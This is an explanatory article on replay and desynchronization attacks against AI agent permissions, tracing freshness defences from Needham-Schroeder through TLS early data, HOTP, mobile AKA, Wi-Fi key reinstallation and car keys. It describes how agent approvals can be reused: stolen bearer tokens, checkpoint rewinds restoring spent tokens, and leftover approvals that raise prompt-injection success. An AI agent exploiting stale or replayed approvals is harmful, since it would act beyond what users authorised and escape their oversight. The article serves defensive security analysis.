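# Replay and state desynchronization attacks on multi-turn agent authorization

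## How can an agent's permission be replayed or fall out of date?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, send messages, edit records or move money. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so most agents need permission before taking them. Permission can come from a person who clicks a button, from a written rule or from an automated check, and it usually leaves a trace, such as a line in a settings file or a signed data object that a bank's computer will accept. A *replay* uses a permission again, or in another setting, beyond what its issuer allowed. In a *desynchronization*, the agent, the issuer and the service that carries out the action have different records of what the agent may do or has already done. An attacker can cause or exploit either one. Both also happen by accident, especially in long agent sessions.

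### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns an answer with no tool request. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) uses the word *harness* for the code that runs this loop, and *agent* for the model operating inside it. The model only produces text, and the harness turns that text into actions, so the harness is a natural place to check permissions.

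With that check added, the loop has four steps (Wang, 2026, *Approval Laundering*): the model proposes an action, the harness checks it, a human approves it, and a tool executes it. The harness often skips human approval. It first compares the proposal with a policy, such as a list of allowed commands or an "always allow" rule the user saved earlier, and asks a person only when the policy does not settle the matter.

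In August 2026, Anthropic began to make an automated classifier, instead of the user, the default reviewer of permission requests in Claude Code, its coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had already written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. These are Anthropic's own figures, from an article that argues for the change, but the company has no obvious reason to exaggerate how readily its users approve prompts.

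Standing rules matter more here than one-time approvals. A one-time approval should end with the command it was given for, but a rule stays in its file until somebody removes it. The classifier mode suspends the broadest allow-rules without deleting them, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

This simple loop becomes a record-keeping problem as the prompt gets longer. Bolin writes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and the prompt grows with each one. Once it passes a set size, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items. If the user changes the agent's permissions mid-session, Codex appends a message with the new permissions and leaves the old message in place, because editing earlier text would force the system to redo work it could otherwise reuse. The prompt can therefore contain two descriptions of what the agent may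 do, with the outdated one first, or a condensed account of a payment from an hour ago. Neither has to cause an error, but the prompt is a poor place to check whether a permission is still valid.

Human reviewers also become less careful over long sessions. Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

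An agent may also request an action that has already happened after its work is interrupted. This can occur when a tool times out and the agent tries again, when it hands part of the job to another agent, when it waits overnight for a person's answer, or when its process crashes and the harness restarts it from a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of its state. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents repeat such requests. They gave models from three families high-risk actions and left the outcome unclear, for example by withholding the confirmation. Across 10,152 runs, the agents proposed an equivalent action again at a rate of 39.8%. The rate doesn't estimate everyday use, where most calls simply succeed or fail, because every run was designed to have an unclear outcome. But it does mean that designers can't treat repeated requests as an oddity.

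### Approval, token and effect

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Bob $500, a payee and sum taken from *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The request is plausible, since *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, includes buying personal items among the jobs that agents could handle.

Saying that the agent "has permission" to make the payment covers several things that can occur separately. The *approval* is the user's decision that the agent may send Bob $500. The *token* is a data object that the bank accepts as evidence of that decision. (It is unrelated to the tokens of text that a language model reads and writes.) The *effect* is the money arriving in Bob's account. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls the component that makes an effect lasting the *sink*, which here is the bank's payment system. The *commit* is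 the moment at which the transfer becomes final, and the *commit boundary* is the last point at which the system can still withhold the effect.

The numbers of authorizations, tokens and transfers need not match. Xu and colleagues define an authorization by the action it covers, the particular confirmation the user gave, and a budget, which is the number of times the action may happen. The budget for Bob's payment is one. A token only represents the authorization, and under this definition an issuer can make two tokens for the same one. A single token can also produce two transfers if the bank does not notice that it has seen the token before. And a transfer can go through while the message confirming it gets lost, which leaves the agent with no record of the transfer.

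A well-made token narrows some of these gaps. *AGENTCAP* (2026) proposes a token, signed by a policy engine, that names the agent, the action, the resource, the session, an expiry time and the number of calls the agent may make, among other fields. Anyone who can verify the signature can confirm that these fields are genuine without contacting the issuer. But the signed fields don't reflect anything that changes after signing. The token for Bob's payment still shows its starting budget of one call after the agent has used that call, and it looks the same if the user has changed her mind. The design therefore places a gateway in front of the action. The gateway checks the token against current records of revocation (withdrawal before expiry) and remaining budget, and also checks which agent is presenting the token and what that agent is requesting.

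### Where the records sit

Those current records are part of the *authorization state*, which is everything on file about what someone has permitted, used, changed or withdrawn. It is stored in at least three places. The agent and its harness hold the conversation, the saved allow-rules, the checkpoints and any tokens the agent has received. The issuer, which turns approvals into tokens, holds the list of approvals users have given and withdrawn. The bank holds the ledger that shows whether the money moved, and perhaps a list of the tokens it has already accepted.

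Each of these records can be accurate while the payment is still wrong. Santos-Grueiro describes an agent that prepares to release a piece of software and loses its only approval just before the release. The release still goes ahead, against the owner's wishes, because the files and the destination have not changed and nobody checks the approval service. Splitting the records across more parties makes this worse. In his account, an approval service, a resource service and an orchestrator (the program that coordinates several agents) may each hold one fact on which the permission depends.

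Rewinding an agent also puts its records out of sync with those of outside services. Zheng and colleagues point out that restoring a checkpoint returns the agent's own state to an earlier moment but cannot undo what the agent did to outside services. For example, if the harness restores the agent to the minute before it paid Bob, the agent's state no longer includes the payment, but the bank's ledger still does.

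*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, reports that the works dealing directly with permission are recent and few. The research it covers has mechanisms to grant and check permissions, but almost none to withdraw them while the agent runs, let them age, or audit whether an action rested on authority that was current at the time. Santos-Grueiro's paper and Xu and colleagues' paper each address part of this gap.

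### Five ways for one payment to go wrong

The approval to pay Bob can fail in at least these ways:

- **Theft.** Someone copies the token and presents it to the bank, which accepts it because it is a *bearer token*, one that works for whoever holds it.
- **Another payment.** The token shows that the user approved a transfer but not which one, so the agent can use it to send $5,000, or to pay Carol.
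- **Withdrawal.** The user cancels after the agent has read the approval, and the payment goes through because nothing checks again before the commit.
- **A second token.** The bank pays, its confirmation gets lost, the agent asks again, and the issuer supplies a fresh token that pays Bob another $500, a failure that Xu and colleagues call *semantic replay*.
- **A rewind.** Someone restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment, and the spent token is back in its state as though unused.

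The bank could keep a list of the tokens it has accepted and refuse any that comes back. Older security protocols do something similar with nonces, timestamps and counters, which help a receiver recognise an old message. The list would stop the token that the rewind brought back, but it would stop the thief only if the agent had spent the token first. It would not stop the payment to Carol or the cancelled payment, because in both cases the bank is seeing the token for the first time. It would not stop the second $500 either, because the second token is new. Depending on the case, the bank also needs to know who may present the token, which payment it covers, whether the user still agrees, or how often the user agreed to pay.

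### Attackers, insiders and ordinary faults

Zheng and colleagues describe two kinds of attacker. One is an outsider who controls a service that the agent calls. Bob would be one if he ran the service that confirms receipts and stood to gain whenever a crash made the agent start over. The other is an insider, such as an employee with legitimate access to the rewind function, who uses it to recover a permission that the agent has already used. The insider doesn't need a stolen password or a flaw in the rewind function.

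The same failures also happen without an attacker. Zheng and colleagues collected reports of repeated or leftover actions in twelve agent frameworks, the toolkits and products for building and running agents. Users reported duplicate emails from CrewAI, repeated charges from the automation tool n8n, and a tool in Claude Code that ran a second time after the user had approved it. We can't tell from bug reports how common these failures are, and many of the reports involve duplicate actions but no token or approval. They do show that the mechanisms that can repeat an action are already in wide use.

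A bank that receives a second request to pay Bob cannot tell from the request whether it is a copied authorization or an honest retry. A filter that looks for malicious behaviour won't catch an honest retry. The usual protection against honest retries relies on the caller to send the same request again with the same reference number, so that the service can match the two. Zheng and colleagues observe that a language model, asked to try again, tends to compose a slightly different request, which may prevent a match. Xu and colleagues therefore include both copied authorizations and harmless retries in one threat model, and for both they ask only whether the action happened more often than the user allowed.

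### How this differs from prompt injection

The best-known attack on agents is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file that the agent will read. It affects the first step of the loop by changing what the agent tries to do. Replay and desynchronization affect the later steps, where the harness or the service decides whether to allow the action. A payment can go out twice even when the agent is trying to do exactly what the user asked. Wang studied failures of this kind using only ordinary tasks in specially prepared environments, with no injected text anywhere in the agent's context. The security organisation OWASP makes a similar distinction in its list of the main risks to agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which puts hidden prompts under "Agent Goal Hijack" and leaked credentials under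 "Identity & Privilege Abuse".

A prompt-injection attack can exploit an old approval. An injected instruction to do something serious will often trigger a permission prompt, which gives an attentive user the chance to refuse. If an old approval still covers the action, no prompt appears. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that leftover approvals raised the success rate of prompt-injection attacks by as much as 35.1 percentage points over a clean start.

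Progress against injection does not carry over to the other ways an agent's permission can fail. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts, and none succeeded against three Claude models running with the automated reviewer. Those attempts tested whether outside text could redirect the agent. If an agent loses the bank's confirmation and asks to pay Bob again, nothing has redirected it, and a reviewer that compares the request with the user's instructions will find that they match.

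## What did protocol designers learn about proving that a message is fresh?

Designers of computer networks faced the bank's problem of telling a copied request from a genuine one in the 1970s, when they began to use encryption to let machines identify each other over lines that anyone could tap. Syverson's *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* gives an example in which Ann authorises a transfer between two accounts by encrypting the request with a key that only she knows. Eve can't forge such a request, but she can record Ann's and send it again later, so that the money moves twice. *Freshness* is the assurance that a message belongs to the present exchange and is not such a recording.

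### The 1978 key exchange

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, assumed an intruder on every path of the network who could alter, copy or replay whatever passed. Two computers, A and B, want to talk privately but have no key in common. Each of them does share a secret key with a trusted server, so the server can make up a new *session key* for their conversation and get it to both. This takes five messages:

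1. A sends the server both names and a *nonce*, a value that A has not used before.
2. The server replies under A's secret key. The reply contains A's nonce, B's name, the session key and a sealed note for B. Inside the note are the session key and A's name, encrypted under B's secret key so that only B can open it.
3. A forwards the note to B, which opens it and learns the session key.
4. B makes up its own nonce and sends it to A, encrypted under the session key.
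5. A subtracts one from B's nonce and sends back the result, again under the session key.

Each part of the second message blocks a specific attack. Without A's nonce, an intruder could replay an earlier reply and make A reuse an old session key. Without B's name, the intruder could change the name in A's request before it reached the server, and A would then mistake the intruder for B. Abadi and Needham explain in *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols* that the subtraction in the last message only has to make the answer different from the challenge. Otherwise an attacker could send B's own message back, and B might take it for A's answer.

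A knows that the key is new because A included a nonce in the request for it. The message B received contains nothing B chose, so Needham and Schroeder saw that B could check whether the key was new only by remembering every key A had ever used. They added the last two messages so that B would not have to do this.

### An old key accepted as new

Needham and Schroeder ended their paper with a warning that such protocols are prone to subtle errors that normal operation is unlikely to reveal. Three years later, Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco found one in the exchange. An attacker who has recorded the sealed note from an old conversation, and has since obtained its session key, can send the note to B again. B opens it, finds a properly sealed key and sends a challenge under that key, which the attacker can answer. B now believes it is talking to A, though A may be switched off. *Authentication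 Revisited* later summarised the criticism, stating that an attacker could keep up this pretence indefinitely.

The last two messages show that somebody currently holds the session key. Token designs that require proof of possession still rely on a similar check. B also needed to know when the server had created the key, but the exchange did not include this information. Abadi and Needham generalized this into the principle that a recently used key may still be old, and an attacker may already have it. They add that the handshake was never intended to show that the key was fresh. This is a little generous, because the original paper introduces the handshake as B's guard against replayed copies of the note.

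Denning and Sacco repaired the protocol by having the server put the time into the sealed note. B compares that time with its own clock and refuses a note that is too old. By the time an attacker gets the session key, the note will usually have expired. In the version in the protocol library of LSV, a French research laboratory, the timestamp replaces the nonces and the exchange shrinks to three messages.

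The library also lists a weakness that Gavin Lowe published in 1997. If someone delivers the third message twice, B accepts both copies and concludes that A wants a second session. The timestamp correctly shows each time that the server made the note recently, but B also needs a record of the notes it has already accepted.

Abadi and Needham describe another repair that needs no clock. B gives the server a nonce and the server includes it in the sealed note, so B gets the same assurance that A always had. This requires more communication before the conversation can start. Needham and Schroeder had avoided timestamps because timestamps would have required a reliable source of time across the whole network.

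### Nonces

A nonce in a challenge proves that the answer came later, because nobody can answer a challenge before seeing it. The challenger has to remember the nonce until the answer arrives, but the other side doesn't need to keep a lasting record. Neither side needs a clock, and answers can arrive in any order because each one identifies its challenge. If the challenger crashes and forgets an outstanding nonce, it can't recognise the answer and has to ask again, which causes a delay but is still safe.

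All of this depends on the nonce being new. A challenger that draws a large random number each time can rely on never repeating one. If it uses a counter instead, it must preserve the counter's value through a crash, because after a reset it would reissue old challenges for which an attacker may have recorded the answers.

Attackers can exploit predictable nonces even when no one loses any memory. Abadi and Needham discuss a computer that asks a time server for the current time and includes a nonce in its request. An attacker who can guess the nonce can request the time early, save the server's answer, and deliver it when the computer asks, which sets the computer's clock back. Abadi and Needham propose encrypting the nonce under the key that the computer shares with the server, so that nobody else can make the request early.

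The main drawback of nonces is the extra round trip, during which both parties have to be available. That rules them out for electronic mail, where the sender may have gone home by the time the message arrives.

### Timestamps

Needham and Schroeder used timestamps for mail. Each message carries the time it was sent, precise enough that no two messages from one sender have the same timestamp. The recipient keeps a register of the sender and timestamp of each message it receives. It sets an interval long enough to cover both the largest difference between clocks and the longest delivery delay, and refuses any message that is older than the interval or already in the register. It can delete entries older than the interval, since it would refuse copies of those messages for their age anyway. If the interval is one hour, the recipient refuses a copy that arrives after ten minutes because the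 message is in the register, and one that arrives after two hours because it is too old. Messages can arrive in any order within the hour.

A timestamp alone proves at most that the sender's clock showed a certain time when the sender made the message. The register ensures that the recipient accepts the message only once. The sender needs a good clock but doesn't have to store anything. The recipient needs both a clock and the register, and if it loses the register in a crash, it will accept a second copy of anything sent within the past hour.

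A recipient whose clock is slow may accept messages that have expired. A fast clock on the sender's side causes a less obvious problem, which Abadi and Needham take from work by Li Gong. If the sender's clock is an hour ahead, an attacker can keep a copy of a request and use it an hour later, when its timestamp looks current, perhaps from the sender's own workstation. Abadi and Needham therefore require the difference between clocks to be much smaller than the age at which a message expires. They also treat the mechanism that keeps clocks synchronized as part of the security system, since anyone who can change a clock can make an old message look new.

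Designers accepted these drawbacks. *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces* (Neuman and Stubblebine, 1993) reported that timestamps were used by most authentication services in production, including Kerberos, a login system based on the 1978 exchange. Timestamps let a user authenticate several times without going back to the server each time.

### Counters

Two parties that exchange many messages can number them. The sender stores the next number to use, and the receiver stores the highest number it has accepted and refuses any message whose number isn't higher. The same cryptographic protection has to cover both the number and the message, or an attacker could put a new number on an old message.

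A counter proves that the receiver hasn't accepted this message before and that the message comes later in the sequence than the ones it has accepted, but it doesn't prove when the message was sent. If an attacker intercepts a message and holds it for a day, the receiver will still accept it if no later message has been accepted in the meantime, because its number is still the next one.

Clock errors don't affect counters, but losing the stored count is serious. If the receiver restarts with an old value, it will accept recorded messages again. If the sender restarts with an old value, the receiver will refuse genuine messages until the sender's count catches up, and an attacker may be able to exploit the procedure that resynchronizes the two counts.

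Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web traffic, numbers its messages without transmitting the numbers. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) specifies that each side keeps its own count of the records that have passed and uses it in the encryption. A copied or misplaced record fails to decrypt because the receiver's count differs from the one used to encrypt it. The two sides' counts stay matched because TLS runs over a connection that delivers data in order.

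IPsec, which protects individual internet packets, has no such guarantee. Packets can overtake one another on the way, and a receiver that insisted on rising numbers would throw away many genuine ones. So it uses a *sliding window*, a short stretch of recent numbers for which it remembers exactly which have arrived. Suppose the window covers four numbers, and messages 1 to 4 have arrived:

| Message arriving | Receiver's decision | Window afterwards | Marked as received |
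|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Accepts: higher than any so far | 4 to 7 | 4, 7 |
| 5 | Accepts: in the window and unmarked | 4 to 7 | 4, 5, 7 |
| 5 again | Refuses: already marked | 4 to 7 | 4, 5, 7 |
| 10 | Accepts: higher than any so far | 7 to 10 | 7, 10 |
| 6, for the first time | Refuses: below the window | 7 to 10 | 7, 10 |

The receiver can't avoid wrongly refusing message 6, because it no longer has a record for that number and can't tell a late original from a copy. A wider window makes such losses rarer but takes more memory. The receiver also has to verify that a message is genuine before it moves the window. Otherwise, a forged message with a very high number would make it refuse everything the real sender sent afterwards.

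### Fresh messages in the wrong place

A replay attack can work even with a message that is only seconds old, if the attacker can use it somewhere its sender never intended. Syverson's 1994 taxonomy covers these cases by classifying replays according to where the copied message came from and where it ends up.

The copy may come from an earlier run of the protocol (which Syverson calls a *classic replay*), another run in progress at the same time (an *interleaving*), or an earlier step of the same run. The attacker can send it back to its sender (a *reflection*), pass it to a third party (a *deflection*), or deliver it late to the intended recipient (a *straight replay*). Any origin can occur with any destination. Denning and Sacco's old note is a classic replay. The subtraction in the 1978 exchange guards against a reflection.

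Syverson then used these categories to work out how far each common defence reaches:

| Defence | Replays it can stop | Replays it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checking freshness alone | Classic replays | Interleavings, and replays within one run |
| Tying each message to one run | Classic replays and interleavings | Replays within one run |
| Binding the sender's name to the message | Reflections | Deflections to a third party, and straight replays |
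| Using keys that fix both sender and recipient | Reflections and deflections | Straight replays |

One of Syverson's examples is an interleaving attack on a variant of a protocol by Raphael Yahalom. The attacker starts a second run with B before the first has finished, then uses B's reply in the second run to complete the first. B created all of this material moments earlier, so it passes a freshness check. The attack works only if B fails to notice that one field contains two nonces joined together, and then accepts a nonce where the protocol calls for a key. Both would be errors in the software as much as in the protocol, and Syverson acknowledges that the attack depends on them.

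Also in 1994, Abadi and Needham looked for design rules that would prevent such confusion. Their first principle is that the meaning of a message should depend only on its content. For example, if a server wants to tell A that it received a nonce and then issued a key for talking to B, the message should include the nonce, the key and the names of the server, A and B. If the recipient has to infer any of these from the context, an attacker may be able to supply a different context. Abadi and Needham gave names a separate principle because designers so often leave them out.

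One protocol that breaks this rule comes from Denning and Sacco's own 1981 paper. In their public-key protocol, A signs a session key and a timestamp, then encrypts the result so that only B can open it. The signed part doesn't include B's name, so a dishonest B can open the message, encrypt the signed part again for a third computer, C, and impersonate A until the timestamp expires. C's freshness check correctly succeeds, because A did sign that key a moment ago. The fix is for A to sign both names along with the key and the timestamp, so that C can see the key was meant for a conversation with B.

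Abadi and Needham found similar omissions in other published protocols. In one by Lu and Sundareshan, neither party received a message that contained the other's name. The designers published a correction after Abadi and Needham contacted them.

Abadi and Needham had made a related mistake themselves. In an earlier analysis with Michael Burrows, they suggested that one encryption step in a protocol by Otway and Rees was unnecessary because it covered only a nonce, which needn't be secret. Wenbo Mao and Colin Boyd later explained that the encryption tied the nonce to the names of the two parties. The server's reply left out those names and relied on the nonce to identify the parties. Abadi and Needham propose adding the names to the reply, so that the protocol needs less encryption and the nonce only has to prove freshness. They advise designers to decide which of these jobs a nonce has to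 do, because a nonce that can show the order of events may not be enough to show whom a message concerns.

They present these principles as informal guidance, neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct protocol. Their evidence is a set of published errors that the principles would have prevented. These examples can't show how many errors the principles would miss, but they do show that specialists repeatedly left out names, even in protocols that checked freshness. By the same rule, Ann's transfer request should contain both accounts, the amount, and something that makes the request unique, and an approval has to identify the action it covers.

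### Early data in TLS 1.3

The protocols so far failed because of an oversight, but TLS 1.3 includes a feature whose designers deliberately gave up some replay protection for speed. RFC 8446 specified TLS 1.3 from 2018 until July 2026, when RFC 9846 replaced it, as the RFC Editor's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026) announced. The new edition is a minor update that keeps the version number, and it lists no technical changes to this feature's replay rules.

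In an ordinary TLS 1.3 connection, the client and the server exchange random values before the client sends any application data. A recording of that data is useless in another connection, because the server will have chosen a different value. This exchange delays the data by one round trip. A client that has connected before can avoid the delay with *early data*, also known as 0-RTT, for zero round-trip time. It encrypts a request with a key it kept from the previous connection and sends the request with its first message, usually together with a session ticket that identifies the key to the server.

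Needham and Schroeder had suggested a similar shortcut in 1978. A could keep the session key and the sealed note for regular partners and skip the first two messages. Because this reused the key, they changed the remaining messages so that A and B would each challenge the other. Early data, by contrast, is sent before the server can issue a challenge, so it contains nothing the server chose for this connection, and a recording of it is identical to the original.

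The standard states that TLS doesn't guarantee protection against replay of early data between connections. Rescorla warns that if an application ignores this, an attacker could repeat a purchase or a money transfer, or replay a deletion so that it takes effect after a new item is created. Even requests that change nothing can leak information if an attacker repeats them often enough and measures how the server responds.

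The simplest way to limit the damage is for the server to keep a database of the tickets it has issued and delete each one when a client uses it. A client whose ticket is not in the database then has to go through the ordinary exchange. However, all the machines that serve a large website would have to share the database.

Alternatively, a server can record the opening messages it has seen within a limited period and refuse early data when one repeats. With an age check to keep the list short, this is essentially the mail register of 1978. *Anti-replay protection*, a section of the manual for the widely used TLS library GnuTLS, describes this method, and the library lets the operator set the length of the period. The standard also says that a newly started server should refuse early data until it has been running for a full recording period, since it has no record of what arrived before it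 started.

The age check isn't enough by itself, because on the internet it has to allow for about ten seconds of error. Rescorla points out that a large system could receive billions of copies of a message in that time.

Not every operator will maintain shared records, so the minimum requirement is only that each server instance accept a given piece of early data at most once. A site with fifty independent instances might still accept it fifty times. The client cannot find out which protection a server has, so it must limit early data to requests that are safe to repeat. TLS software must leave early data off until an application enables it, and must not resend refused early data unless instructed to by the application. An application protocol may use early data only if its designers have written down which messages are suitable.

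A request can still be duplicated even if every server keeps perfect records. An attacker can copy a client's opening message to a second group of servers that doesn't share records with the first. The first group processes the request. The second rejects the early data and falls back to the ordinary exchange, and a client that retries will send the same request again over a connection with full replay protection. Each group has accepted the request once, and TLS can't detect the repetition. The application has to recognise it, and Rescorla notes that any application whose clients retry needs that ability anyway.

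## Why is recovering lost synchronization a security risk?

A server that refuses old messages relies on a record, such as a counter or a list of used tickets, and the other party often keeps a matching record. The two records can disagree after an ordinary fault, such as when a message is lost after its sender has counted it, a battery runs flat, or a computer crashes halfway through an update. The parties then need a *resynchronization*, a procedure for agreeing on a current state again.

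During recovery, an honest user whose record is out of sync can look much like an attacker with an old copy. A verifier that refuses everything that doesn't match its record can permanently lock out an honest user over a small fault, while a more lenient one may accept an attacker's old state along with honest mistakes. Designers have to choose how much mismatch to tolerate, and several widely used systems checked less during recovery than in normal use.

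### One-time passwords

The login codes specified in *HOTP* (M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues, 2005) are a simple case, because the security lost by tolerating a loss of synchronization can be calculated. The user carries a small device that shares a secret key with the server, and both keep a counter. Each time the user asks for a code, the device advances its counter and computes a number of at least six digits from the key and the counter. The server advances its counter only after a successful login. If the user presses the device's button by accident, the device's counter moves ahead, and a server that checked only its own current value would refuse every later code.

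The server therefore has a *look-ahead window*. It calculates the codes for the next *s* counter values and accepts a match with any of them. If its counter is at 100 and *s* is 10, it accepts the codes for 100 to 109. If the user sends the code for 104, the server moves its counter to 105, which also cancels the four codes it skipped. If nothing matches, the counter doesn't change. The window never extends backwards, so the server won't accept a code that has already been used.

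Each value in the window is one more right answer for somebody who is guessing. For *v* attempts and codes of *d* digits, M'Raihi and colleagues approximate the attacker's chance as:

success probability = *s* × *v* / 10^*d*

| Window (*s*) | Attempts (*v*) | Digits (*d*) | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 6 | 1 in 2,000 |
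| 10 | 5 | 8 | 1 in 2,000,000 |

Their analysis also shows that watching earlier logins gives the attacker practically no advantage, provided the function that produces the codes is as unpredictable as cryptographers believe. Operators still have to choose a sensible window. The documentation of Radiator Software, which makes login servers, gives a default of the current value plus the next 10, but the setting goes up to 65,535. At that maximum, five guesses at a six-digit code would succeed about 28% of the time. (The simple formula gives 33%, because it is accurate only for small probabilities.)

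The server also has to limit *v*. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend locking the account after a set number of failures and informing the user. This stops the guessing, but it lets anyone who can submit wrong codes lock the account. Their alternative is a delay that grows with each failure, for example five seconds after the first and ten after the second. At that rate, 100 guesses take about seven hours, and the owner can still get in eventually. The limit has to apply across all login sessions, or an attacker could guess in many at once.

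If a device has drifted far out of sync, the server may ask for two or three codes in a row. With a window of 1,000, five guesses at a pair of six-digit codes would have about a 1 in 200 million chance of success, compared with 1 in 200 for a single code. Li (2020), in *RFC Errata*, quotes another method from the standard's appendix, in which the device sends its counter value with the code. The server checks that the value is neither behind its own nor too far ahead, then tests the code against that value alone. Only one code is then correct, whatever the window size, so an attacker who makes *v* attempts at a six-digit code has a *v* in a million chance of success.

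Asking for consecutive codes makes guessing harder but does not prevent replay, because an attacker who has recorded two consecutive old codes can submit them to meet the requirement. Only the rule that the counter never moves backward blocks those codes.

### The recovery message in mobile networks

Mobile networks also use a counter, but the user's side checks it. A phone's SIM card must verify that a challenge comes from the subscriber's own operator and isn't a recording. Since 3G, networks have used a protocol called AKA (authentication and key agreement) for this. The card and the operator's home network share a secret key, and each keeps a 48-bit sequence number. The home network issues a challenge containing a random value, its sequence number and a cryptographic checksum computed with the key. The card accepts the challenge if the checksum is correct and the number is higher than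 its own by less than a set margin.

The protocol would not have needed a shared number if the phone had supplied a nonce. *New Privacy Threat on 3G, 4G, and Upcoming 5G AKA Protocols* (Borgaonkar, Hirschi and colleagues, 2019) explains that this would have taken three messages instead of two and involved the home network every time. Phones also had little computing power when the designers made this choice, around 2000.

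If the checksum is right but the sequence number is out of range, the card replies with its own sequence number, and the home network adopts it. This number rises with each authentication, for instance when the subscriber makes a call or sends a text, so it reveals something about the subscriber's activity. The card therefore hides it by combining it with a mask computed from the secret key and the random value in the challenge.

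Borgaonkar and colleagues found that a card that receives the same challenge twice uses this same mask both times. Anyone who compares the two replies can cancel out the mask and see which bits of the sequence number have changed. In a normal challenge, the sequence number protects against repetition. The recovery message had a checksum to show it came from the right card, but no equivalent protection against repetition.

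The researchers demonstrated the leak on commercial 4G networks in several European countries, using their own test cards, and learned at least the ten lowest bits of the sequence number. An eavesdropper who takes two readings at different times can estimate how busy the subscriber was in between, even if the phone was far away during that time. The leak doesn't expose the secret key or the content of calls.

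Researchers had formally analysed AKA several times before this. All but one of the analyses that Borgaonkar and colleagues discuss left out resynchronization, and the exception was too simplified to reveal this leak.

Repairs have been slow. Borgaonkar and colleagues proposed encrypting the sequence number instead of masking it. Two years later, 3GPP, the body that writes the mobile standards, listed seven candidate solutions in a draft, *Study on authentication enhancements in 5G System* (2021), but the draft's conclusions dealt only with other problems. 3GPP's *TS 35.249* (2025) specified a replacement for the function that generates the mask. The replacement is optional, so an operator has to enable it and, because the card computes the mask, also needs cards that support it. A newer set of algorithms, MILENAGE-256, already includes an equivalent protection. *Active Attack Resilience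 in 5G* (2025) still lists inference of the sequence number among the protocol's privacy weaknesses.

Error messages can also reveal whether a particular subscriber is nearby. A phone that receives one of its own old challenges reports a synchronization failure, whereas any other phone reports a bad checksum. Pierre-Alain Fouque and colleagues designed a variant called PRIV-AKA to prevent this sort of tracking. *The 5G-AKA Authentication Protocol Privacy* (2018) then showed that an attacker could put a phone and its home network permanently out of sync under PRIV-AKA, after which the phone would reject every further message. A phone in that state is also easy to track, so PRIV-AKA failed to prevent tracking.

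### Key reinstallation in Wi-Fi

When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a new key. If the access point gets no reply to the third message, it recovers by sending that message again, because either the message or the reply may have been lost.

In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens disclosed that many devices reinstalled the key they were already using when they received the second copy. Reinstalling the key reset two counters to their starting values. The device used one counter to give each outgoing packet a fresh nonce, and the other to recognise incoming packets it had already seen. After the reset, it encrypted new packets with old nonces and could accept old packets as new. According to *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, an attacker could replay, decrypt or forge packets, depending on the network's encryption protocol.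 The same fault affected several other Wi-Fi handshakes, including the one that distributes the key for group traffic.

In the slides *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef (2017) points out that the handshake had looked secure. Apart from password guessing, nobody had attacked it successfully in over a decade. Researchers had proved that the key it produced stayed secret and, separately, that the encryption protocol was secure. The attack contradicted neither proof, because the key did stay secret and security proofs for this kind of encryption assume that a nonce never repeats under one key. The failure occurred between the handshake and the encryption, when the device put the key into use.

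Manufacturers could fix this with a software update, without replacing the protocol. An updated device still answers a repeated third message, so it can join the network even if an earlier answer was lost, but it no longer reinstalls the key or resets the counters. Devices that never received an update are still vulnerable.

### Car keys that accepted an older count

A remote car key works much like the one-time-password device. Each press sends a code derived from a counter, and the car should reject any code from behind its own count. In publicly documented systems, the car accepts a code immediately if it is fewer than 16 steps ahead. If the gap is larger, up to about 32,000 steps, the car requires a second press and accepts only if the two codes are consecutive.

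*RollBack* (Csikor, Lim and colleagues, 2022) found that in 14 of the 21 cars tested, a short series of old codes made the receiver set its counter back to match them, so codes that the owner had used since then became valid again. The owner's key still worked normally, presumably because the car treated it as being some way ahead, so the owner had no sign that anything had happened. The researchers kept two recorded signals for about 100 days to check that age made no difference.

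The researchers tested Asian makes available in Singapore, using their own cars and those of friends and relatives, so the results don't show how common the problem is in cars generally. Cars from Honda, Hyundai, Kia, Mazda and Nissan were affected, so the fault isn't limited to one model or brand. All four Toyotas in the table refused the old codes. The age of the car made no clear difference.

Nobody has confirmed the cause, but Csikor and colleagues suspect the procedure for registering a new key. In chip maker Microchip's documented version, the receiver takes two consecutive signals from the key and stores their counter value. It doesn't compare that value with an earlier one, which is reasonable for a key it has never seen. If a receiver never left this registration mode, or registered a known key a second time, it would overwrite the current count with an old one. But several of the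 affected cars behaved in ways this procedure doesn't explain, such as requiring more than two signals.

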